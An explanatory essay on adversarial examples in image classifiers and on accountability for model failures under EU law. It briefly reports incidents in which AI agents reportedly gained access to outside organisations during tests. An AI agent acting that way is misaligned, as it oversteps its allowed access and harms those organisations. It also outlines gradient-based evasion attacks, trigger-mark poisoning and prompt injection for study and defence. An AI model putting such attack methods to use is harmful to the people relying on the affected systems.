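# Accountability for machine-learning failures: tracing adversarial errors to causes inside the model

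## What is an adversarial error, and what is inside the model that makes it?

In machine learning, a programmer sets out the general form of a calculation instead of writing rules for the task, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside it until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. The result is called a model. Lenders use models to assess mortgage applications, and courts have used them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Accountability for a model's harmful mistake means that someone must explain why it happened and justify their conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. An investigator can look for the faulty line of code in ordinary software, but a learned model has no such line, so the investigator has to work from the numbers that training produced.

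Adversarial examples are a useful test of how far those numbers can explain a mistake. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although the correct answer is still the same. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of an altered picture of a panda that people cannot tell from the original but that the model gets wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered a series of photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every one "ostrich". An investigator who has the model and the altered picture can reproduce such an error as often as necessary, but its cause is harder to establish. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*,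 Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) reviewed more than a decade of theories and found no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

### One image through a classifier

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, called the input and usually written x. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 in all.

The classifier passes the list through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and adds a constant called a bias. In many image networks the unit then replaces a negative total with zero. The result is called an activation, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 100 layers and carries out about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, *Explaining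 Explanations*, 2018).

The last layer produces one number for each class, called the class score or logit. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the score for class c as z = w · h, where h is the list of activations that reaches the last layer and w is the list of weights for that class. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The class with the highest score is the decision. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If "panda" scores 5, "gibbon" scores 3 and there are no other classes, the probability of "panda" is 88%.

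The model's parameters are its weights and biases, and ResNet has about 50 million of them. Training sets the parameters, which then stay the same for every picture the model classifies. The model computes its activations afresh for each picture. An adversarial example does not change the parameters and acts only through the activations. An investigator therefore needs the picture as well as the parameters to reconstruct what happened, because the same parameters give correct answers on other pictures.

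The loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The gradient lists, for each adjustable number, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. During training, the adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, and the procedure repeatedly nudges each one in the direction that lowers the loss. An attack can use the same calculation with the parameters fixed and the pixels as the adjustable numbers.

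### The definition

Formally, an adversarial example is an input x′ = x + δ where the perturbation δ has size at most ε, the model's prediction for x′ differs from its prediction for x, and the true class is the same for both. In a targeted attack, the new prediction must also be a class the attacker has chosen.

Two common measures of size are the largest change to any single number in the input and the straight-line distance between the two images. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, researchers usually set ε to 8/255 under the first measure, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. This means no value may change by more than about 3% of its range.

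An attacker finds δ by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moving every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. Stronger attacks repeat this process many times and bring the total change back within the limit ε whenever it goes over.

The condition about the true class affects what counts as an error. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compare three existing definitions. The loosest requires only that the prediction change. The second requires the new prediction to be wrong for the altered input, and the third requires it to differ from the true class of the original. If a model labels a photograph of a wolf "dog" and a small perturbation changes the label to "wolf", the loosest definition counts this as an adversarial example, although the model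 is now right. The three definitions agree whenever the model was right about the original and the perturbation doesn't change the true class. In their view, both conditions nearly always hold for accurate models and small perturbations. Whether they hold in a given case still depends on someone's judgement of what the picture shows.

### Other ways for a model to go wrong

Models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Salvatore and colleagues report that ResNet-50, a 50-layer version of ResNet, labels 76.52% of unaltered test pictures correctly, so it gets roughly 23 of every 100 wrong. Under a standard set of attacks its accuracy is 0%, but the attacks account for only about 77 of every 100 errors, because the model gets the other 23 wrong without them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues separate the two kinds of error by measuring attack success only on pictures that the model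 classified correctly beforehand. Accuracy under attack then equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that fail, which is zero for ResNet-50.

Poisoning is an attack on the training data. The attacker plants misleading examples before or during training, and training builds their effect into the parameters. The model may then err on unaltered inputs. An attack that alters only the input is called evasion, and adversarial examples are of this kind. An investigator can therefore look for traces of evasion in the input and traces of poisoning in the training data and the parameters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a taxonomy of such attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks among its categories, with further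 ones for systems that generate text or images.

Language models fit the formal definition only loosely. Text comes in separate units, so an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount, and an open-ended answer has no single true class. Crafted text can still mislead these models. The taxonomy calls this direct prompt injection when the user types the text into the prompt, and indirect prompt injection when someone places it in a document that the model later processes. Salvatore and colleagues suspect a deeper similarity to images. They think that for any given next word, there are probably exponentially many nonsense sequences after which a language model would rate that word as highly likely, but they did not test this.

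### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues had already found that the direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network kept 51% accuracy under random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable, but fell to 0% under adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large. They thought of adversarial examples as rare "pockets" that random sampling would hardly ever hit, while other researchers blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks for them.

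A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued the opposite, that the networks were too linear. The argument starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights are w and a perturbation δ is added to the input x, the score becomes w · x + w · δ, so the perturbation shifts it by w · δ. If no input value may change by more than ε, the score rises most when each value with a positive weight is raised by ε and each value with a negative weight is lowered by ε. With n input values and weights of average absolute value m, these changes add up to a total shift of ε × m × n.

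If a model has 1,000 inputs with weights of average size 0.1, and each input changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, each change adds only 0.001 on average, but together they add 1.0. If a score above zero means "seven" and a score below zero means "three", an image of a three that scored −0.4 now scores 0.6 and is labeled a seven. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.03, which is why noise does so little damage. With 10,000 inputs and weights of the same average size, changing each input by 0.01 could shift the score by as much as 10.

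Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that separates handwritten threes from sevens. With ε at 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% on altered ones. An ε of 0.25 would be a large change to a photograph, but these digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them after the change. The same one-step method made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Deep networks consist largely of near-linear parts because such parts are easier to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this near-linearity also makes the networks vulnerable.

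*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) predicts from the account that all linear classifiers should have adversarial examples and that the problem should get worse as the number of inputs grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues have since measured the effect of input size in deep networks. They shrank the same photographs to several sizes, trained separate networks for each size, and recorded the average squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool the most robust network 90% of the time. This value was about 6 to more than 20 times smaller at 400 × 400 pixels than at 64 × 64, depending on the set of photographs.

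The linear arithmetic gives the right direction for the effect but a poor estimate of its size. The larger images have about 39 times as many inputs, so the squared change would shrink by a factor of about 1,500 if the weights and the distance to the decision boundary stayed the same. Neither has to stay the same in practice, so the comparison is rough. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

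Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and change slope at the borders between them. If the linear explanation held in its original form, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region, or at least in regions with similar slopes. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed every border on the straight line between the two. The line crossed many regions, and the gradient along it differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks were more linear than ordinary ones, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that linearity causes adversarial errors.

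The linear hypothesis has other gaps. On a truly linear function, a single step finds the worst perturbation, but Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks with many steps work better on real networks. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded from the start that their hypothesis did not explain all of a deep network's mistakes. It also does not explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. Later theories attribute this to patterns in the training data that predict the right answer but that a small perturbation can reverse (non-robust features), or to the way a network represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition).

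Salvatore and colleagues propose a theory that attributes adversarial errors to high dimensionality but not to linearity. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned the image to a chosen class with high confidence. They repeated this many times to map the region that the network assigns to that class. For ResNet-50, the region extended in more than 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 20. A region that extends in so many dimensions lies close to almost any image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Across 18 networks for CIFAR-10, the more robust ones had regions of lower dimension. This is a correlation, and the causal argument comes from a simplified geometric model.

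### General and case explanations

Each of these theories is a general explanation of why some kind of model makes a kind of error. After a particular failure, people usually want a case explanation of why one model made one error on one input. Gilpin and colleagues make a related distinction between explaining how a network processes an input and explaining what information the network contains. They write that explaining the processing answers the question "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?", and they compare the answer to a record of each step a program took.

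Suppose the classifier with 1,000 inputs receives two images of a three, one with a score of −0.4 and one with a score of −3. The worst perturbation adds 1.0 to each score. This raises the first to 0.6, so the model errs, but raises the second only to −2, so the answer stays correct. The linear explanation applies equally to both images, so it cannot explain why only one failed. For that, an investigator needs the starting score and the list of 1,000 separate contributions, which together account for the error completely. But the list describes only one model and one image, so it cannot show whether other classifiers share the weakness. If a classifier had weights a tenth as large, its score would shift by only 0.1, and it would still label an image with a score of −0.4 correctly. An investigator could not tell from the list which kind of classifier is typical.

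A patient person could read a list of 1,000 terms, but the equivalent record for ResNet would run to ten billion operations. Gilpin and colleagues observe that a network's owner can always give a perfectly complete explanation by disclosing all the parameters and arithmetic, but that the most accurate explanations are not easy for people to interpret. A usable explanation of a case therefore has to leave out nearly everything, and someone has to decide what to keep. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to offer a simplified description to win trust when its users cannot understand its limits.

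## What does accountability require when a learned model fails?

An explanation can leave out more or less depending on who asked for it and what they may do with the answer. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) gives an influential definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist.

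Bovens was writing about European Union officials, but the definition also fits a company that sells a model. Suppose a clinic uses a classifier to screen photographs of moles for skin cancer. An intruder in the clinic's network slightly alters one photograph, the classifier labels a melanoma "harmless", and the patient gets treatment months too late. If the manufacturer posts the model's parameters online the next day, it has been transparent but not yet accountable by Bovens's definition, because no particular forum has examined the information or had a chance to question it, and the manufacturer faces no consequences if the information is useless. Bovens treats openness as a precondition of accountability and requires that consequences at least be possible, although they can be as informal as bad publicity.

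The definition also concerns conduct. A classifier has no conduct to justify, so the forum has to find a person or organisation whose choices led to the wrong label.

### The problem of many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies the same four barriers to machine learning.

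Nissenbaum called one barrier to accountability the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a system, it can be hard to tell whose contribution caused a harm, and the people closest to the failure often did not make the decisions behind it. The problem arises at four levels: no single person in a company makes all the decisions about a product, different teams and outside suppliers write its parts, the finished program depends on other programs, and the fault may lie in the hardware.

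Machine learning increases the number of people involved. For the mole classifier, one group may have defined the task and collected the photographs, while another chose the type of network. Developers then trained many versions and kept the one that scored best on a measure such as average accuracy. Other people installed it and were supposed to monitor it. The manufacturer may also have started from a pre-trained model, itself built by many people, that another company released for general use.

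The other three barriers are excuses. Developers can call errors "bugs" that no one could have avoided. People can blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting. And software companies can claim ownership of a program but disclaim liability for it in the licence terms.

The first of these excuses is more plausible for learned models than for ordinary software, because even a good model makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose developers can say that any misdiagnosis was one of the expected 6%. The excuse is weaker for adversarial errors, because the developers measured the 94% on ordinary photographs, and accuracy under attack can be far lower, as it is for ResNet-50.

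Investigators of a learned model also can't ask why someone wrote its decision rule as they did, as they could with ordinary software, because nobody wrote it. The rule "emerges automatically" from the data, as Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) put it in *Accountable Algorithms*, and the source code shows only the learning method. An investigator who traces the patient's misdiagnosis to a set of weights will therefore not find a person who chose their values.

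People chose the training photographs, the type of network, the loss and the tests, and someone decided to sell the product. Kroll and colleagues add that using a system nobody can interpret, when an interpretable one was available, is also a design decision. An explanation that stops at the parameters leaves out all of these choices. Cooper and colleagues likewise hold that an interpretable model may help to identify who is accountable but is not enough on its own. They are fairly optimistic, though, about tracing a harm through the stages of development, which they regard as a solvable technical problem.

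### What an explanation has to provide

After the missed melanoma, the patient wants to know whether the classifier made a mistake, what would have led to the right answer, and where to complain. A court has to decide whether the product was defective, whether the defect caused the harm, and who must pay. A regulator needs to know whether the manufacturer broke a rule and whether patients at other clinics are in danger. The manufacturer's engineers want to know which change to the data, network, or training would prevent similar errors. The patient and the court mainly need a case explanation, while the regulator and the engineers also need a general one.

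Existing law gives some idea of what an explanation of a model's failure should contain. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) reviewed when American law requires people to explain their decisions. It found that the law is inconsistent about when an explanation is required but fairly consistent about what counts as one. An explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases were decided differently.

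All four askers need to be able to reconstruct the decision. For the mole classifier, they need the photograph exactly as the model received it and the version of the parameters in use that day. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a doctor can usually give reasons for a diagnosis afterwards, whereas an AI system stores nothing about its decisions unless its designers planned for that. If the clinic kept only the label "harmless", no forum could establish that an attack had happened.

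The account also has to be faithful, meaning it must describe the computation the model actually performed. Otherwise the forum judges something that did not happen, and the engineers repair the wrong part. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite research showing that the reasons people give after the event are notoriously inaccurate too. An account of a model's failure is easier to check, because investigators can run the model again.

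Accountability also requires explaining what would have changed the outcome. The political scientist Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, lists "assigning causality and responsibility" among the tasks of accountability, together with establishing facts, applying standards to conduct and being able to impose sanctions. In the patient's case, if the classifier labels the unaltered photograph correctly, the perturbation caused the error. This takes seconds to check. Whether the manufacturer could have prevented the error depends on how the classifier would have behaved if the manufacturer had, for example, trained it on adversarial examples. Answering that requires training another model, or arguing from what such training has done for similar ones.

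A forum cannot judge whether anyone did wrong from a causal account alone, even a complete one. It also needs a standard, such as a rule that a medical classifier must withstand every perturbation up to a given size ε. Cooper and colleagues see robustness research as useful to accountability because it makes developers define precisely what they expect of a model.

Finally, somebody has to answer for the failure, though Cooper and colleagues note that this need not be the person who caused it. A legal system can designate a company because it has the money to pay compensation, because it can explain the product, or because of its position in an organisation. An investigator cannot find either the standard or the answerable party by inspecting parameters, so the debate about whether to look inside the model concerns the first three requirements.

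### The dispute over looking inside

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) states a strong form of a common view: when an AI system causes harm, it must be possible to trace its reasoning in order to diagnose the problem and assign responsibility. Several influential proposals require less than this, or something different.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues, who are lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, distinguish explanation from transparency. A judge can ask a person for reasons without tracing the signals between the person's neurons, and the group thinks a similar approach works for AI. To check whether a lender's model used race, an investigator can resubmit an application with only the race changed. If the decision changes, race played a role. The law requires no further explanation, so the lender can keep its trade secrets.

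They make the idea precise by treating the explanation as a second system that produces a rule people can understand for each input x. The rule is locally faithful if its predictions match the model's for x and for small changes to x. Anyone who can run both systems can measure how often this holds. A regulator could then require explanations to be faithful in a certain share of cases.

Adversarial examples are a problem for this proposal. Doshi-Velez and colleagues expect probing to work because developers train models to have fairly simple decision boundaries, so that tiny changes to the input do not alter the output "in large and chaotic ways". In an adversarial example, a tiny change does alter the output this way. For example, the linear classifier with 1,000 inputs scored the altered three at 0.6 instead of −0.4. Restoring a single input to its original value lowers the score by only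 about 0.001 and the answer stays "seven", so probing the inputs one at a time would suggest that none of them mattered. An investigator would have to restore about 600 of them together to change the answer.

If the original image has survived, the investigator can simply run the model on both versions to show from the outside that the perturbation caused the error. Outside testing also works much better on a loan application, which has a few meaningful entries, than on a photograph. Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that turning pixels into terms people understand remains a technical challenge. A harder limit is that their measure compares outputs, so a rule can match the model on every variation someone tried and still describe a different computation. If an attacker had poisoned the training data so that a small mark in the corner of a picture always produced "harmless", tests without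 the mark would never reveal the poisoning.

In *accountable algorithms* (2016), a blog post on their work, Kroll and colleagues argued that neither publishing the code nor relying on outside tests works on its own, and that there is little point in asking whether a system is fair before establishing that it follows a fixed procedure. They use the term procedural regularity to mean that the operator applies an announced set of rules consistently in every case. Cryptography can help to prove this. Before using a model, a company can publish a commitment, a short value calculated from the model that does not reveal its contents. If the company later swaps the model, the commitment no longer matches. A zero-knowledge proof can also show that the committed model produced a particular output, again without revealing the parameters.

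Such proofs would help the patient reconstruct what happened, because the manufacturer could not secretly replace the classifier and deny the error. But the classifier processed the altered photograph with the same parameters and arithmetic as every other photograph, so the procedure was regular even though the diagnosis was wrong. Kroll and colleagues concede that consistent rules can be bad, and they extend their methods to some substantive requirements, such as ignoring an applicant's race. Extending them to adversarial errors would first require someone to specify exactly which changes to a photograph should not affect the diagnosis. Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider formal guarantees the best form of accountability where they are available, but think that few real settings are specified precisely enough for them.

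The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that important decisions call for models simple enough for people to understand directly, not opaque models explained after the fact. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, and one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Rudin also disputes that simple models must be less accurate. In one of her examples, three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as a commercial risk score used in American courts.

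This argument is strong where the inputs are things like age and previous offences, but weaker for photographs, where a single pixel means nothing on its own. Simplicity also does not protect a model from attack. The linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked is about as simple as an image classifier can be, and it still got nearly every altered digit wrong. An investigator could fully explain each of those errors, which would help a court but would not have given the patient a correct diagnosis. A simpler model may also be less accurate. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that if a system that is harder to explain makes fewer mistakes overall, it may be better to use it and monitor its errors. Rudin would ask for evidence that the simpler model is worse, and a manufacturer that chose the opaque one should be able to supply it.

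On this evidence, outside tests and procedural proofs can settle much of the patient's case by establishing which model ran and whether the perturbation changed the answer. Access to the model's internals matters more when the original photograph is missing, when outside tests may have missed something, or when engineers need to know why the classifier was so sensitive. Doshi-Velez and colleagues leave the company to determine that "next level of cause", such as bad training data or a bad algorithm.

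### What a person can demand under European data protection law

The European Union has written several of these requirements into law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, gives people rights over automated decisions that use their personal data. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", and another court then asked the EU's highest court what the company had to provide.

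The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this in case C-203/22, which it summarised in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give them to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

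The ruling therefore covers both faithfulness and what would have changed the outcome, but it leaves room for argument about method. A company could try to satisfy it with a simple rule that usually matches the model, and a critic such as Rudin could reply that the company never applied that rule.

### How a presumption replaces a causal proof

The patient with the missed melanoma wants compensation, which product liability law provides. The European Parliament and Council revised the EU's rules on *liability for defective products* (2024) in Directive 2024/2853, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The new rules cover products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers earlier ones.

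Article 10 of the directive requires the patient to prove the damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but the patient need not show that the manufacturer was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires, and a weakness in cybersecurity can be a defect. The damage here is easy to prove. To prove the defect and the causal link, the patient would ideally explain how a particular property of the network turned a tiny change in a photograph into the wrong label, but researchers themselves often cannot explain this.

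Under Article 9, a patient who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by restricting access to documents or hearings. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, in which case a manufacturer could not just hand over millions of parameters.

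Article 10 then lets the court presume what the patient cannot prove. The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

In their introduction to the rules, the Parliament and Council give a missing logging function as an example of such a breach, if EU or national law required the product to have one. Once the patient has established a defect, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if that kind of damage typically goes with that defect.

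A more general presumption covers cases that are still too complex to prove after disclosure. Suppose the evidence shows that the clinic's backup of the photograph differs slightly from the version the classifier received, that the classifier labels the backup correctly, and that the classifier's accuracy drops sharply under attack, but nobody can say which part of the network was responsible. The patient can argue that proving the rest would be excessively difficult. The European Parliament and Council give a claim that requires explaining "the inner workings of an AI system" as an example of such difficulty. The patient then has to show only that a defect is likely, or that the defect is a likely cause of the harm, and the court must presume the missing element.

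The manufacturer can contest all of this. It might show that the melanoma was already untreatable, or that the classifier would have misread the original photograph too, although the second argument could expose another defect. The manufacturer has the model and the engineers, so the directive puts pressure on the party best able to explain the failure. But it can also choose to pay without explaining anything, and the patient may then be compensated without anyone finding out why the classifier failed. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that under strict liability the reasons for a defendant's decision do not affect the outcome, and the same holds here.

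The directive also simplifies the problem of many hands, at least for the patient. If the manufacturer built in a defective component from another company, the patient can claim the full amount from either. A manufacturer that uses free software from a non-commercial project is liable for defects in that software, and the project is not. Under Article 13, the manufacturer's liability for damage caused by a defect is not reduced because a third party, such as the intruder, also contributed to the damage. How to divide responsibility among those involved is a separate question.

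A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. This defence may prove important for adversarial errors, but it would be hard to argue for the weakness in general, because researchers have known about adversarial examples since 2013. Nobody knows how to remove the weakness completely, but that does not help the manufacturer, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether anyone could repair it. The manufacturer has a better argument if every available classifier has the same weakness, because it can then say that the public has no right to expect one without it. Courts have yet to decide, since the new rules do not cover products sold before 9 December 2026.

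### Logs, robustness and incident reports in the AI Act

Compensation does little for regulators and engineers, who need records and an agreed standard. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains rules on both, mainly for systems it classifies as high-risk. Some of these are stand-alone systems used for purposes such as recruitment or law enforcement. Others are products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products.

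In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed many of these rules in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), citing delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will supervise and assess AI systems. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay for high-risk systems affects only Chapter III of the Act. That chapter contains the rules on logging and robustness but not those on incidents and explanations.

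| Article of the AI Act | What it requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for products |
| 15 | High-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate | Same as Article 12 |
| 73 | Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026 |
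| 86 | Organisations that use certain stand-alone high-risk systems must explain the system's role in a decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026 |

Article 15 is unusual in naming adversarial examples, but it does not specify how large a perturbation a system must withstand, so a forum would have to take that standard from elsewhere. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate an incident as well as report it. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction protects the ability to reconstruct the error.

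The articles in the last two rows both refer to high-risk systems, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act. Despite the listed start dates, it is therefore unclear how much anyone can demand under these articles before December 2027. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that the European Commission has still not published its final guidance on incident reports, which was due in August 2025.

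The delay also weakens the new liability rules. A patient harmed by a mole classifier bought in 2027 could not obtain a presumption of defect by showing that the product lacked the logs or robustness the AI Act requires, because those requirements apply to medical devices only from August 2028. The patient would have to rely on other safety law or on the remaining presumptions. Article 86 would not give the patient a right to an explanation either, since it covers stand-alone systems and not medical devices.

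### The argument over a separate liability law

Product liability leaves some victims out. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. Someone who loses a job offer because of a faulty recruitment model, or a company whose systems an AI agent breaks into, has to sue under national law and will often have to prove fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made such claims easier by letting courts order disclosure and presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the system's output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

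The centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over AI liability rules when the European Parliament returned to the issue in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Alex Agius Saliba, for the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal of the AI liability directive a big mistake and asked the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that when a phone charger explodes, people hold the manufacturer liable and do not call the charger innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and needs less regulation.

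The comparison with chargers is weaker than it was, because the new product rules will treat software makers much like charger makers. Van Sparrentak's call for a law that also covers testing and development addresses a clearer gap, since a manufacturer can escape product liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the renewed debate to incidents in which AI agents reportedly gained access to outside organisations during tests.

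Kokalari's argument gives some reason not to add a second set of rules before the first has fully taken effect. But while the AI Act lets authorities demand information and impose fines, it gives an injured person no right to compensation. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told Jahangir that another centre-right member, Axel Voss, had criticised the Commission's enforcement of the Act and said that companies were doing too little to avoid losing control of their models.

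## Do adversarial errors come from patterns in the training data?

The linear explanation leaves open why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these weights reflect real but faint patterns in photographs, which help to predict the correct label but which people do not notice. On their account, training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns these patterns along with visible features such as ears and tails, and an attacker can reverse the faint patterns with a change too small to see. If this is right, a network can make adversarial errors even when its training has worked as intended.

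### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a single number. They consider two classes, write the correct label y as +1 or −1, and rescale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Their definitions then depend on the average value of y × f(x), which is positive when the feature tends to have the same sign as the label:

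- A feature is useful if this average is positive on ordinary data.
- A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has applied the worst permitted perturbation to every input.
- A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push the average below zero.

Suppose two measurements help separate melanomas (y = +1) from harmless moles (y = −1), and the two kinds are equally common. Border irregularity averages 1 for melanomas and −1 for harmless moles, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A faint texture averages 0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If both measurements follow bell curves within each group, the border alone classifies 84% of cases correctly and the texture alone 98%. Let f(x) be a measurement rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1 across both groups. The average of y × f(x) is then 0.71 for the border and 0.89 for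 the texture. If an attacker can change each original measurement by up to 0.03, these averages can fall to 0.69 for the border and −0.45 for the texture. The texture is therefore a non-robust feature, even though it is the more useful of the two when there is no attack.

A classifier trained for accuracy will rely heavily on the texture. If the measurements vary independently, the most accurate linear rule weights each by its average divided by its variance, so the border gets a weight of 1 and the texture gets 200. A typical melanoma scores 1 × 1 + 200 × 0.02 = 5. Lowering the texture by 0.03 reduces the score by 6 to −1, which the rule classifies as harmless. The rule classifies almost 99% of unaltered moles correctly, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to drop the texture.

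Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this problem mathematically and trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. A change of 0.03 is small by the attacker's measure but equals three standard deviations of the texture.

These definitions depend on which perturbations someone chooses to permit, and they do not mention human eyesight. People may also be able to see some of the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of the images.

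### Training data rebuilt from robust features

If non-robust features make networks vulnerable, ordinary training on data without those features should produce a more robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. Nobody can remove such features by hand, so the researchers used an adversarially trained network to filter them out.

The researchers took a training image, for example of a dog, and recorded the activations it produced in the robust network's second-to-last layer. They then picked another training image at random, adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations, and labeled the result "dog". Because the starting image was picked at random, any pattern that the robust network ignored should no longer have predicted the label. They rebuilt the whole training set this way, trained a new network on it by the ordinary method, and tested that network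 on the original test images. As a control, they also rebuilt the data using an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

| Training method and data | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
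| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Here ε limits the straight-line distance between the two images. Under the weaker attack, changing only the data raised accuracy from 4.49% to 48.20%, so the vulnerability cannot come from the training method alone. But the rebuilt data gave much less protection than adversarial training, and Ilyas and colleagues could explain only part of the gap.

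### Training on images with the "wrong" labels

Their other experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify images. They trained an ordinary network and altered every training image slightly until the network assigned it to a chosen target class. They labelled each altered image with its target class and trained a new network on only these images.

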